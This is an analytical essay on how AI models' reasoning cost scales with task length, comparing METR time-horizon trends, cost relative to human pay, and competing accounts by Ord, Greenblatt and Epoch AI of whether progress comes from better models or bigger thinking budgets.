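A model can be cheaper but slower than a person, or faster but more expensive. One informal estimate is that models reason about 300 times as fast as people. This is based on the assumption that a large model writes 100 tokens a second around the clock, while a person thinks at one token a second for eight hours a day. The model is then 100 times as fast and works three times as many hours.

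The estimate's weak point is its assumption that human thought can be counted in tokens. One token a second is about 45 words a minute, but people speak at around 150. If people think as fast as they speak, the estimate falls from 300 to 90. Much of an expert's thinking may not be in words, and nobody knows how many tokens it would equal.

The useful comparison is how long a model and a person take to finish the same task, and the model's time depends on how many tokens it needs. On a task that takes a person an hour, a model generating 100 tokens a second is 100 times as fast if it needs 3,600 tokens, ten times as fast if it needs 36,000, and no faster if it needs 360,000. AISI's rule of thumb is that hour-long tasks need millions of tokens, which would take at least 2.8 hours to generate one after another at that speed. Agents probably take less time than this, because much of the total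 is likely to be text they read, which is faster to process.

The effort exponent affects speed the same way it affects cost. Suppose a model is 100 times as fast as a person on one-hour tasks and its token use grows with an exponent of 3. It would be only as fast as a person on ten-hour tasks. In the earlier example, the model and the person cost the same at seven hours, so on tasks between seven and ten hours long the model would be faster but more expensive.

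Faster reasoning also does not shorten the wait for experiments. If a 40-hour project has 30 hours of thinking and ten hours of waiting, a model that thinks 100 times as fast still needs 10.3 hours, which is less than four times as fast overall. In METR's speedrun experiment, Opus 4.8 cut training time by about 1.5% in a run that lasted up to five days and used 32 GPUs. At the contributors' usual rate, a person would need about 24 hours of work, or three working days, to achieve the same gain.

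When people work with models, the human hours needed to reach a given result may matter more than the model's own speed. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active working time to make a training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup. The pilot compared the models only as assistants, so it does not show how fast either would have been alone or how long people would have taken without AI.

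## Separating better models from bigger thinking budgets

A new model may complete longer tasks than its predecessor because it is more capable, because it had a larger thinking budget, or both. Comparing the two models' effort curves on the same tasks can separate these explanations, but only if the researcher runs each model at several budgets.

### Comparing two generations

The comparison has five steps:

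1. Give both models the same tasks, with the same tools and instructions.
2. Run each model at several budgets, recording the outcome and full cost of every attempt.
3. Plot cost against human time on log-log axes, with the success rates alongside.
4. Compare height and slope on the tasks that both models usually complete.
5. Find where each model's cost starts to rise faster than human cost, and where the model stops succeeding.

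Step 4 uses shared tasks because a new model's additional successes are mostly on harder tasks, which can raise its average cost per success even if it is cheaper than the old model on every task. But shared tasks are short compared with the longest tasks the new model can do, so step 5 is needed to measure those.

A new model's cost curve may be lower, flatter or longer than the old model's. In the invented example below, the old model costs $2 per hour of human work on tasks that take a human up to four hours. Beyond that, its cost rises with the cube of task length. Each new model differs from the old one in only one of the three ways.

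| Task length | Person | Old model | Lower: half the cost | Flatter: exponent of 2 after 4 hours | Longer: proportional up to 16 hours |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 hour | $100 | $2 | $1 | $2 | $2 |
| 4 hours | $400 | $8 | $4 | $8 | $8 |
| 16 hours | $1,600 | $512 | $256 | $128 | $32 |
| 64 hours | $6,400 | $32,768 | $16,384 | $2,048 | $2,048 |

A test of tasks under four hours would detect only the lower curve. The flatter and longer curves happen to meet at 64 hours, so telling them apart requires the 16-hour tasks. At 256 hours, the model with the flatter curve would cost a quarter as much as the one with the longer curve.

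Price changes can look like changes in the model. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, which makes it much cheaper than Fable 5.1. Customers can also pay double for a version that runs 2.5 times as fast. Using the fast version would double the height of the cost curve even if the model wrote the same tokens.

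### Larger tasks or a larger share of human pay

Higher spending per task may only mean that the tasks are larger. Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, argues that it counts as inference scaling only if it raises the human-cost fraction, which is a model's cost on a task divided by the cost of paying a person to do it.

Suppose a model's time horizon rises from 4 to 16 hours, and people charge $100 an hour. The old model cost $8 on a four-hour task, or 2% of the $400 a person would charge. If the new model costs $32 on a 16-hour task, that is still 2% of the $1,600 a person would charge. The model's cost quadrupled because the task is four times as long, and the developer could repeat the gain without getting any closer to human cost.

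If the new model costs $640 instead, its cost is 40% of human pay. That is 80 times the old model's cost, with a factor of 4 from the larger task and a factor of 20 from higher spending per hour of human work. Relative to human pay, the old model's cost could have risen 50-fold before matching it, while the new model's can rise only 2.5-fold. On a logarithmic scale, this one generation closed 77% of the gap between the old model's relative cost and human pay.

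### Dividing the credit

A rise in the fraction does not show how much of the longer horizon came from the extra spending. For that, the researcher needs both models at both spending levels. Suppose the horizons are:

| | At 2% of human cost | At 40% of human cost |
|---|---:|---:|
| Old model | 4 hours | 5 hours |
| New model | 8 hours | 16 hours |

If we raise the old model's budget first, its horizon goes from 4 to 5 hours, and replacing the model then raises it to 16. On a logarithmic scale, the budget accounts for 16% of the total gain. If we replace the model first, the horizon goes from 4 to 8 hours, and raising the budget then raises it to 16, so the budget accounts for 50%.

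Both calculations are correct. They differ because the new model makes better use of a large budget, so part of the gain required both changes. Greenblatt thinks some 2025 advances were of this kind, probably including those behind gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but that most of the year's progress came at a roughly constant fraction of human cost.

### The first reasoning models

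A dispute about the first reasoning models centers on how much of their improvement came from better models and how much from bigger thinking budgets. In 2025 the research organization Epoch AI estimated their gains over ordinary language models. It fitted an S-shaped curve relating earlier OpenAI models' test scores to their training compute, then used the curve to calculate how much more training compute GPT-4o would have needed to match a reasoning model.

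On GPQA Diamond, the science test, OpenAI's o1 performed like a GPT-4o trained with about nine times as much computation. Estimates for other tests and models ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central value of about 10. The actual increase in training computation was probably less than 20%.

Epoch AI then tried to separate the effect of reasoning training from that of longer thinking. It compared Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, assuming that the newer model was the older one with reasoning training added. Switching extended thinking on and off in Claude 3.7 Sonnet suggested that training and longer thinking contributed about equally. The shares are equal on a logarithmic scale, so a tenfold gain would be two gains of about 3.2 times multiplied together.

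However, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor even with extended thinking off. Some of the gain that Epoch AI credited to training therefore came from longer answers. Turning on extended thinking multiplied the token count by another 10 to 20.

In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord corrected for this by comparing the models at equal token counts. He drew a line through Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores at different amounts of thinking and extended it back to the number of tokens Claude 3.5 Sonnet used. The gap between the models at that point measures the benefit of training. The rest of the improvement came with additional tokens.

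| Test | Gain at equal tokens (points) | Gain from more tokens (points) | Share from more tokens |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MATH level 5 (high-school competition math) | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (competition math) | 4 | 45 | 92% |

These shares come from one pair of models, and the exact values depend on extending a straight line. Accuracy cannot go below 0% or above 100%, so the true relationship must bend somewhere. When Ord used S-shaped curves instead, longer thinking still accounted for most of the improvement.

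The calculation also credits the thinking budget with gains that required training. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could use up to 30 times as many tokens productively because it had been trained to. The comparison didn't test Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the same budget, so the earlier table has no result in its top right cell. Ord's 82% is best understood as the share of the gain that customers pay for again on every question.

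This was also inference scaling by Greenblatt's definition, because the test problems had not become larger. But the model's cost started very low compared with a person's. Suppose a person paid $100 an hour takes five minutes to solve a problem, and a model's tokens cost $15 per million. Going from 1,000 to 30,000 tokens raises the model's cost from 0.2% to 5.4% of the person's. Another 30-fold increase would make the model cost more than the person.

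### What logarithmic axes hide

Plots of accuracy against thinking usually show tokens on a logarithmic axis, which makes the gains look steady. Ord points out that a straight line on such a plot means each equal step in accuracy needs several times as many tokens as the last. If every tenfold increase in tokens adds 20 percentage points, a model using 1,000 tokens needs 9,000 more to gain the first 20 points and another 90,000 to gain the next 20.

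Anyone who wants a higher score has to spend many more tokens, but that does not show that effort rises faster than the amount of work. Suppose a test's tasks take humans between one minute and 1,000 minutes, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, and a model needs 1,000 tokens for each minute of human time. A budget of 10,000 tokens covers tasks of up to ten minutes, which are a third of the test. A budget of 100,000 covers two-thirds, and a million covers all of it. Accuracy rises by the same amount with each tenfold increase in tokens, even though the model's effort exponent is exactly 1.

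Real math tests do not have such an even spread of tasks, and a model may use extra tokens to check its work instead of solving longer problems. Telling these cases apart requires knowing how long each problem takes a human, which an overall accuracy score does not include.

### Between reasoning models

The move to reasoning models happened only once, so Ord considers it more important to compare successive generations of them. Ballon, Algaba and Ginis made an early comparison of this kind in *The Relationship Between Reasoning and Performance in Large Language Models* (2025). They tested OpenAI's o1-mini and its successor, o3-mini, on the 4,428 olympiad-level problems of Omni-MATH, which cover six areas of math, and sorted the problems into four difficulty levels. Another language model graded the answers.

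At its medium setting, o3-mini was more accurate than o1-mini in every area. The distribution of reasoning tokens was almost the same for both models on the problems each one solved, so the improvement did not come from longer reasoning. Since o3-mini solved more problems, and harder problems generally took more tokens, it may well have used fewer tokens than o1-mini on the problems both could solve.

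Raising o3-mini from the medium to the high setting increased its accuracy by about four percentage points and at least doubled its token use, including on problems it could already solve at medium. Switching from o1-mini to o3-mini gave a larger gain than this bigger thinking budget did.

Ballon and colleagues also compared answers of different lengths, controlling for the area and difficulty of the problem. Accuracy fell with each additional 1,000 tokens, by 3.16 percentage points for o1-mini, 1.96 for o3-mini at medium effort and 0.81 at high effort. Problems at the same difficulty level still vary in difficulty, and models write more when they are stuck, so this doesn't show that extra thinking caused mistakes. The smaller fall at high effort is partly arithmetic, since using twice as many tokens for the same answers roughly halves the fall per 1,000.

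These models are long out of date, and OpenAI has not published their sizes, so equal token counts may not have meant equal computation. But the pattern continued in later models. In OpenAI's charts, o3 needed about three times as many tokens as GPT-5 to reach the same scores on software problems and GPQA Diamond.

### Ord's case on agents

Ord asks how the cost of AI agents changes relative to task length. Over the seven years of METR's time-horizon data, models' parameter counts grew about 4,000-fold and the tokens they generated per task about 100,000-fold. Efficiency gains offset some of this, but Ord thinks the cost of the best performance has probably grown exponentially. If that cost has grown faster than the horizon, the horizon trend partly reflects rising budgets.

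Ord used a METR chart of the time horizon each model reaches at different costs. On its log-log axes, every line with a slope of 1 represents a constant cost per hour of human work. Ord slid such a line toward each model's curve until it just touched, and called the point of contact the model's "sweet spot", where the model costs least per hour of human work. Beyond that point, the horizon grows more slowly than the cost.

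At their sweet spots, the models' costs ranged from $0.40 an hour for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and xAI's Grok 4 to $40 for o3, compared with $120 for a software engineer. Costs were much higher near the models' limits. Grok 4's rose to $13 an hour where its curve leveled off.

Ord also marked a saturation point for each model, where a 10% increase in cost lengthens the horizon by only about 1%. Models with longer horizons tended to have a higher hourly cost at both points. Ord calls this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially, and expects the practical use of agents to fall further behind METR's trend.

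The evidence is weaker than the chart suggests. As explained in the previous section, Ord's method divides a budget large enough for long tasks by a shorter horizon, and the chart uses o1's prices for o3 and GPT-5. Applied to METR's individual runs, the same method overstates the typical hourly cost of a successful run near the horizon by 9 to 64 times, depending on the model. Because the error varies so much between models, it could create or hide a trend.

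The curves also do not show the best a model could do at each budget. METR calculated them from runs with a large budget, and an agent that knew it had only $5 might have submitted an answer sooner. Some models did not submit answers until the budget was almost gone, which made their curves jump at the end.

### What successful runs cost

We can test this more directly with METR's individual runs by comparing the cost of each model's successful runs on tasks close to its 50% time horizon with what a person would charge for the same tasks. For leading models of early 2026, a run typically cost about 3% of what a person would charge, and that fraction had not risen as horizons grew from minutes to hours.

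Within a single model, successful runs on longer tasks cost a smaller fraction, probably because models succeed only on the long tasks that happen to be cheap for them. The same selection lowers the 3% figure. Including failed runs raises the fraction for o1 and o3, whose failed runs were expensive, but makes little difference for most other models, and there is still no upward trend.

The trend in this fraction is more reliable than its level. METR recorded only total tokens for most runs, so these costs assume that about half the tokens were input and half output. The human times are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would raise or lower every time horizon by a factor of 2.3. An error of that size in task lengths would put the true fraction between 1.3% and 7%, but the trend would stay flat because the error would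 affect all the models alike.

A second test is to cap spending by stopping any run that reaches a set fraction of what a human would cost for the same task. The affordable time horizon is the longest task on which a model has at least a 50% chance of succeeding within that cap. Since 2024, this horizon has doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months, whether the cap was 1/4 of human cost, 1/32, or absent. If rising budgets had driven progress, it would have grown more slowly under tighter caps.

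On METR's software tasks, the data support Greenblatt's view. Ord is right that giving any one model a larger budget soon brings small returns, but this doesn't imply that each new generation needs a larger budget, relative to human pay, to extend the horizon.

### The cost of a fixed level of performance

Even a gain that depends on heavy spending becomes cheaper later. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) points out that Ord's agent data cover only models that were the best available at release. Smaller models can later reach the same level, partly by learning from the larger models' reasoning. Developers also train models to reason more briefly, and newer chips do more computation per dollar.

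On the math test FrontierMath, o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to reach roughly 27% accuracy in April 2025. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million on its low setting. It used almost nine times fewer tokens, but each one cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold, which would be about fivefold over a full year. Epoch AI roughly estimates that such costs generally fall five to tenfold a year.

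At that rate, the $640 task in the earlier example would cost $32, or 2% of human pay, after 16 to 22 months. This supports part of Ord's argument, because companies would have to wait that long between the first demonstration and cheap use. But the delay would stay about the same unless each new generation started at a higher fraction of human cost.

Epoch AI warns that the fall may slow. Very small models may never make good general agents. Models trained to imitate larger ones also tend to do better on standard tests than on other work, so a cheap model that matches an expensive one on FrontierMath may not match it elsewhere.

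Newer models have continued to perform better while costing less. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, scored twice as high as Opus 4.8 on Frontier-Bench at a lower cost per task, so the gain cannot come from a bigger budget. Opus 5 also reached similar performance with 26% fewer steps on average.

Ord and Epoch AI also disagree about how much additional training can improve models at a fixed token count. In OpenAI's charts for o1, 100 times as much thinking raised accuracy on a math competition from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Ord concluded that training would have to increase 10,000-fold to match a 100-fold increase in thinking.

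Epoch AI replies that this estimate relies on a few points from charts whose horizontal axes have no numbers. It also cites a much smaller experiment in which a better training method had more than twice the slope of an older one. Doubling the slope of the o1 training curve would reduce Ord's figure from 10,000-fold to 100-fold, so one good improvement in method could make the estimate out of date.

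### A measurement that would decide

The best test would run several generations of models on the same long tasks, with budgets set as fractions of human cost. Each agent would know its budget, and the accounts would include failed attempts. Suppose three generations gave these time horizons:

| Generation | At 40% of human cost | At 2%, if the models improved | At 2%, if spending drove the gains |
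|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First | 6 hours | 4 hours | 4 hours |
| Second | 12 hours | 8 hours | 4.5 hours |
| Third | 24 hours | 16 hours | 5 hours |

A chart of the best results would show the horizon doubling each time, whether the models had improved or only their thinking budgets had grown. The horizon at 2% of human cost would double only if the models could handle longer tasks without using a larger fraction of that cost. The affordable time horizons calculated from METR's runs approximate this test, but the agents in those runs had no reason to economize. Few of the tasks were longer than eight hours, so the data are thinnest for long tasks, where the dispute matters most.

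A simpler check is to compare doubling times. If cost at the time horizon doubles every three months and the horizon doubles every four, in a year cost rises 16-fold and the horizon eightfold, so the human-cost fraction doubles. If both double at the same rate, the fraction stays constant. This check requires the cost of tasks near each model's horizon, since the total cost of a set of tasks also depends on how many long tasks it contains.

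METR's experiment on the NanoGPT speedrun comes close to the full design for one open-ended problem. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 cut training time by about 1% and 1.5%, while the two oldest models made no real progress. All the models had the same spending limit, so a higher limit does not explain the newer models' advantage. But METR could not rule out that developers had trained the newer models on this contest.

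Such experiments can also measure when spending more on an agent stops being worthwhile. Suppose a person makes a 1% improvement for every $2,500. An agent makes the first 1% for $500 and another 0.5% for $1,500, then gets stuck. Its expenditure horizon is $3,750, the amount a person would need to match the full 1.5%. But a company should use the agent only for the first 1%, which saves $2,000, and then switch to the person, who can make the remaining 0.5% for $1,250 instead of $1,500.

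METR expects this calculation to stop working if agents' returns no longer fall faster than people's. The two curves would then never cross, and a larger budget would not make the agent more expensive than a person for the same improvement.

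## Inferring the pace of progress from the curve

An effort curve shows how much reasoning effort a model needs to complete a task of a given length, so it also shows the longest task the model can complete with a given amount of effort. We can then calculate how fast the amount of effort would have to grow, or models improve, to produce the growth in time horizons that METR has measured.

### From effort to time horizon

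Suppose a model's effort follows the power law E = a·D^b and a developer allows a budget of B per task. The longest task the model can complete is then

H = (B/a)^(1/b).

Doubling the budget multiplies H by 2^(1/b). At an exponent of 1 the horizon doubles too, but at an exponent of 3 it grows by only 26%, so the budget has to double three times before the horizon doubles once. If budgets grow and nothing else changes,

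horizon doubling time = b × budget doubling time.

If the budget doubled every six months, the horizon would double every six months at b = 1 and every 18 months at b = 3.

Halving a, the cost of a one-hour task, extends the horizon as much as doubling the budget. The two add up:

horizon doublings per year = (budget doublings per year + halvings of a per year) / b.

If effort grows exponentially with difficulty, E = A·g^D, then a budget B gives a horizon of log(B/A) / log g. Each doubling of the budget adds a fixed length, log 2 / log g, to the horizon. If one doubling takes the horizon from one hour to two, the next takes it to three hours rather than four. If the budget doubled at regular intervals, the horizon would grow linearly.

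A longer proportional range extends the horizon without raising the human-cost fraction. In the earlier cost comparison, doubling the range from four hours to eight also doubled the task length at which the model's cost matched a person's. A task of that length then cost twice as much, but only because it was twice as long.

Real tasks scatter widely around any such curve. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) compared agents' token use on 500 software problems with experts' ratings of how long each would take a person. The rank correlation was only 0.32, and 11.1% of the problems rated at over an hour took fewer tokens than the average problem rated at under 15 minutes. A budget therefore covers some long tasks and runs out on some short ones, and H is best understood as the length at which it covers about half of tasks.

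### What a 3.6-month doubling rules out

Kinniment and colleagues report that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. Growth used to be slower. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in the first part of 2025. The last three columns of the table show how much spending per task would have to grow each year to produce each rate if nothing else improved.

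| Period | Doubling time | Growth in horizon per year | Spending, b = 1 | Spending, b = 1.5 | Spending, b = 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Historical | 210 days | 3.3 times | 3.3 times | 6 times | 37 times |
| 2024 | 185 days | 3.9 times | 3.9 times | 8 times | 61 times |
| Early 2025 | 135 days | 6.5 times | 6.5 times | 17 times | 280 times |
| November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10 times | 10 times | 32 times | 1,000 times |

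The bottom right cell is inconsistent with what models cost. Spending a thousand times as much on tasks ten times as long would multiply the human-cost fraction by 100 in a year. Successful runs by the leading models of early 2026 typically cost about 3% of human pay, so models would cost more than people after nine months and three times as much after a year. In METR's data, the fraction has not risen. Token prices would have to fall 100-fold a year to offset such an increase. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a fixed level of performance falls five- to tenfold a year, and that already includes improvements in the models.

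Exponential effort is even harder to reconcile with the growth in METR's time horizons, which rose from about one hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours for public models in November 2026. If each doubling of the budget had added one hour to the horizon, spending per task would have had to grow 67-million-fold.

At b = 1, spending alone would leave the fraction constant, so the bills do not rule out spending as the only explanation, but experiments with fixed budgets do. AISI estimated 80% time horizons on its narrow cybersecurity tasks with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, and found that the horizons had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Because the limit stayed the same, a growing token budget can't explain that trend.

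An individual model could still have a steep curve. If spending stays at a fixed fraction of human pay, an exponent of 3 allows tenfold growth a year if *a* falls 100-fold a year. With an exponent of 1.5, *a* would have to fall only about threefold a year. A longer proportional range could produce the same growth with no fall in *a*.

AISI's results help show which of these is happening. The ratio between a model's horizons at two budgets depends only on b, so if newer models differed only in a, horizons would grow equally fast at every budget. For models released over the past year, AISI found that the horizon trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. The newer curves must therefore be flatter or stay proportional for longer, whether or not they are also lower. McFadyen and colleagues found a similar pattern across three generations of models from both Anthropic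 and OpenAI. The newer models usually pulled ahead at large budgets, where they solved harder tasks and solved them more reliably.

AISI estimates that raising the token budget for frontier models from 2.5 million to 50 million extends their 80% horizon from roughly two hours to 14. Token use therefore grows with task length raised to the power of about 1.5. This exponent is higher than the 0.7 to 1.0 that AISI fitted to the successful run with the fewest tokens on each task, probably because an 80% horizon requires a model to succeed reliably rather than once. Improvement is also uneven, since newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the task set.

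### How far to trust the trend

Individual time horizon estimates are very imprecise. METR (2026) estimated a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The error has historically been about a factor of two in each direction. If one of two estimates made a year apart were off by that much, a 3.6-month doubling time would come out as anything from 2.8 to 5.1 months. The effect is smaller over several years, and smaller still when both estimates err in the same direction because the models were tested on the same tasks.

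The end points of METR's recent data give a somewhat slower rate than the headline figure. Growth from one hour to 27 in 20 months is a doubling every 4.2 months, or about sevenfold a year. The comparison is rough because METR measured the 27 hours on new, harder tasks. Even at this slower rate, spending alone would have to grow almost 400-fold a year at b = 3, so it is still an implausible explanation.

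Uneven task difficulty could distort the trend, but it can't explain the recent acceleration and may have hidden part of it. Fithian found that difficulty is flat for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes, so models should pass through that range quickly, which would inflate earlier growth. The best models were already near an hour in March 2025, and growth has been faster since then than it was in 2024. ErnestScribbler raises the possibility that METR assigned stronger people to harder tasks, which can't be checked with the public data. If so, their times would make the long tasks look too short, and true growth would be faster than measured.

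A forecast from January 2026 shows how hard it is to judge the pace from a few models. Cotra's median forecast for the best measured horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, and the 80th percentile was about 40 hours. In March, after Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours, Cotra wrote that the forecast already felt much too conservative. METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to the original median, although the tasks had changed by then.

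### Logarithmic returns and a gradual transition

Some expect a gradual transition to much more capable AI because thinking longer has diminishing returns. AISI found that each doubling of the token budget on its cybersecurity tasks raises the success rate by about the same amount. A developer therefore can't take an existing model far beyond its rivals just by letting it think longer. New abilities would appear first at very high prices and spread as they became cheaper, which would give others time to notice and respond.

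This argument wrongly treats a constant gain in score as a small gain in ability. As the previous section explained, returns can look logarithmic even when doubling the budget doubles the horizon. AISI found that a budget 20 times larger made the horizon seven times longer on the same kind of tasks where success rises with the logarithm of tokens.

The speed of models weakens the argument further. Extending one hour of thought to 1,024 hours takes ten doublings. A person working full time would need about six months to do that much thinking, while a model that thinks 100 times as fast would need about ten hours. Even if each gain takes more tokens than the last, gains can still come quickly in calendar time, except where the work has to wait for experiments or other people.

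Returns also do not stay logarithmic. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* finds that performance levels off past a certain number of tokens in every release period it examines, though the largest useful budget has grown over time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* suggests one reason. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so repeated attempts help only with the mixed group.

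Plateaus make it harder to gain a large advantage by giving an existing model more compute, but they also remove the warning period that the argument relies on. If the old model can't complete a task with any amount of compute, and the new model can complete it with little, there is no stage when the ability exists but requires a lot of compute.

So far, new models have not jumped far above the trend. Opus 4.6's horizon was about 2.5 times that of Opus 4.5, released two and a half months earlier, while a 3.6-month doubling time would predict 1.6 times. Measurement error could easily account for the difference. In August 2025 Greenblatt also noted that much larger training runs had not produced any very large jumps. Progress has been gradual, without sudden breaks, but at tenfold a year horizons would still grow from a day's work to a year's work in little more than two years.

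### Horizons without a limit

If a model's exponent stayed at 1, it would cost the same share of human pay, say 3%, on tasks of every length. Its affordable horizon would be infinite, because it would complete a ten-year project as readily as a ten-hour one. Exponential growth never reaches an infinite horizon, so horizons must start growing faster than exponentially before developers build such a model, if they ever do.

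The earlier formula for the crossover between a model's cost and a person's shows how this could happen. Halving the gap between the exponent b and 1 squares the crossover length in hours. In the example with a $2 model and a $100 person, lowering b from 1.5 to 1.25 would move the crossover from 2,500 hours to 6.25 million.

Steady progress in flattening the curve would thus produce explosive growth in horizons, even if nothing dramatic happened to the models.

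Forecasters often represent this by making each doubling quicker than the last. If the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon becomes infinite after 3.6/0.1 = 36 months. If each takes 5% less time, the horizon becomes infinite after 72 months, and if they all take the same time, it never does. In the model used by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, changing the parameter for the difficulty of successive doublings can move the predicted arrival of fully automated coding from 2028 to 2050.

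A weakness of the argument is that the line for human cost leaves out people's own failures on long tasks. A model that matched people at every task length could still have a finite 50% horizon, even though it would remain competitive with people at any length.

Evidence for an unlimited horizon also has to come from tasks that a developer can't divide among many copies of a model, such as debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals new problems. METR does not count 1,000 separate one-hour math problems as a 1,000-hour task, because a developer could divide them this way. Any model that can do one such problem has an exponent of 1 on the whole set.

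METR tested one version of the idea, a hyperbolic curve, which reaches infinity at a definite date. It fitted the data on models released between 2019 and March 2025 much worse than an exponential did. Later data fit the argument better, since the doubling time has fallen from about 210 days to 110. But the data would look much the same if growth were exponential and its rate had increased once, in 2024 or 2025.

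AISI's results at two token budgets allow a rough check on whether the exponent is falling. If horizons at 2.5 million tokens double every 4.7 months and the trend at 50 million is 60% steeper, the ratio of the 50-million-token horizon to the 2.5-million-token horizon grows almost threefold a year. That ratio is now about seven, so it would have been about 2.4 a year earlier, which implies that the exponent fell from 3.4 to 1.5. Another year at the same rate would bring the ratio to 20 and the exponent to 1.

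This is the best support for the argument, but a lot could be wrong with it. The 4.7-month figure covers a longer period than the comparison of budgets, the horizons are rounded, and all the tasks are in cybersecurity. An exponent of 1 between two budgets would also not be evidence about tasks too long for the larger budget. The exponent may well stop falling before it reaches 1.

### Growth that bends into an S-curve

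Many quantities that grow exponentially at first level off later. In the logistic curve, the most common S-curve, growth slows in proportion to how much of the ceiling has been used up:

growth rate = r·(1 − H/K),

where r is the early growth rate and K is the ceiling. When H is small compared with K, the curve is almost exactly exponential.

Current data can rule out a ceiling only if the ceiling is close. With a horizon of 27 hours and an early doubling time of 3.6 months, a ceiling of 100 hours would have lengthened the doubling time to 4.9 months. A ceiling of 1,000 hours would have lengthened it to only 3.7 months, a change too small to detect. METR rejects the logistic curve because horizon growth had shown no sign of slowing and small changes in the early data would lead to very different estimates of the ceiling.

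A bend in the measured trend could also come from a shortage of hard tasks. In May 2026 METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. A model that already solves nearly every task in a set can improve a lot with little change in its score. The tasks METR added in November make a false plateau less likely, but the problem will return as horizons grow.

### Growth that follows compute

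The case for a slowdown is stronger when it is based on a cause outside the curve, such as limits on training compute. Developers have trained each generation of models with much more compute than the last, but chips, electricity and money limit how long they can continue. If horizons depend on training compute, they should grow more slowly once compute does.

Suppose training compute grows fourfold a year while horizons grow tenfold. If the two are related by a power law and compute growth falls to twofold a year, horizon growth falls to the square root of ten, or 3.2-fold. The horizon doubling time rises from 3.6 months to 7.2. This assumes that improvements in training methods slow down along with compute growth, which would be true only if researchers need growing amounts of compute to find them.

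*METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, applies this reasoning to reinforcement learning. It estimates that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, and expects slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of compute spending. A developer can quickly raise a small share without increasing total spending, but a 50-fold increase, from 1% to 50%, can't be repeated. The November 2026 figure was still tenfold a year, so the slowdown had not arrived, though the prediction extends through 2027.

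Longer thinking could make up for only a little of the lost growth. MIRI estimates that a developer who trains a model with a tenth of the compute needs about 25 times as much inference compute to get the same performance. For a model that costs 3% of human pay, making up one tenfold shortfall in training compute would raise the cost to about 75%, and making up a second would raise it far above human pay.

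The table below starts each model of growth at 27 hours in November 2026, with a doubling time of 3.6 months.

| Model of growth | November 2027 | November 2028 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Exponential | 270 hours | 2,700 hours |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time | 390 hours | 37,000 hours |
| S-curve with a ceiling of 1,000 hours | 220 hours | 740 hours |
| Growth in compute halves immediately | 86 hours | 270 hours |

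After one year, the first three models differ by less than a factor of two, which is about the usual error in a single time horizon. Another year of measurements could reveal an immediate slowdown in compute, but would probably not distinguish a curve growing toward infinity from one about to level off. After two years the differences are obvious, if METR still has tasks long enough to measure them.

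### Checkable and open-ended work

All these curves describe tasks whose results can be checked by software or against a clear standard. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on such tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on changes in people and organizations. In their view, extending the trend in checkable tasks overstates what models can do in ordinary work.

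One plausible explanation is that reinforcement learning needs a way to tell good results from bad ones, which is easy for code and math but hard for something like choosing a research direction. METR's newer tests fit this explanation. Models failed to design useful evaluations and did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America. Kapoor welcomed METR's move toward more creative tests and was not surprised by the results.

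A forecast depends on whether open-ended ability is merely behind or also growing more slowly. If the horizon on open-ended work is 33 times shorter but doubles at the same rate, it is five doublings behind, or about 18 months at the current pace. If it doubles only half as fast, the 33-fold gap doubles every 7.2 months.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) presents evidence for the second case. OpenAI and Google reported horizons for real work inside the companies, and Naam compared these with the horizons METR's trend would imply for models of the same general ability. At an 80% success rate, the implied horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. From June to October 2026, OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly than the trend predicts.

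The size of the gap is less certain than these figures suggest. Naam had no METR measurements for the models and estimated them from a general index of test scores, so errors in that conversion affect the ratios. The companies' tasks and definitions also differ from METR's, and four months is a short time for comparing growth rates. METR found similar exponential trends in other domains, at very different levels, which supports a constant delay. Kinniment and colleagues report that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too. But the other domains METR studied were mostly standard tests with definite answers, so they are a poor guide to work that has none.

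The claim that checkable tasks overstate current open-ended ability is therefore well supported. The evidence that the gap is growing is much thinner.

### How the AI Futures Project uses horizons

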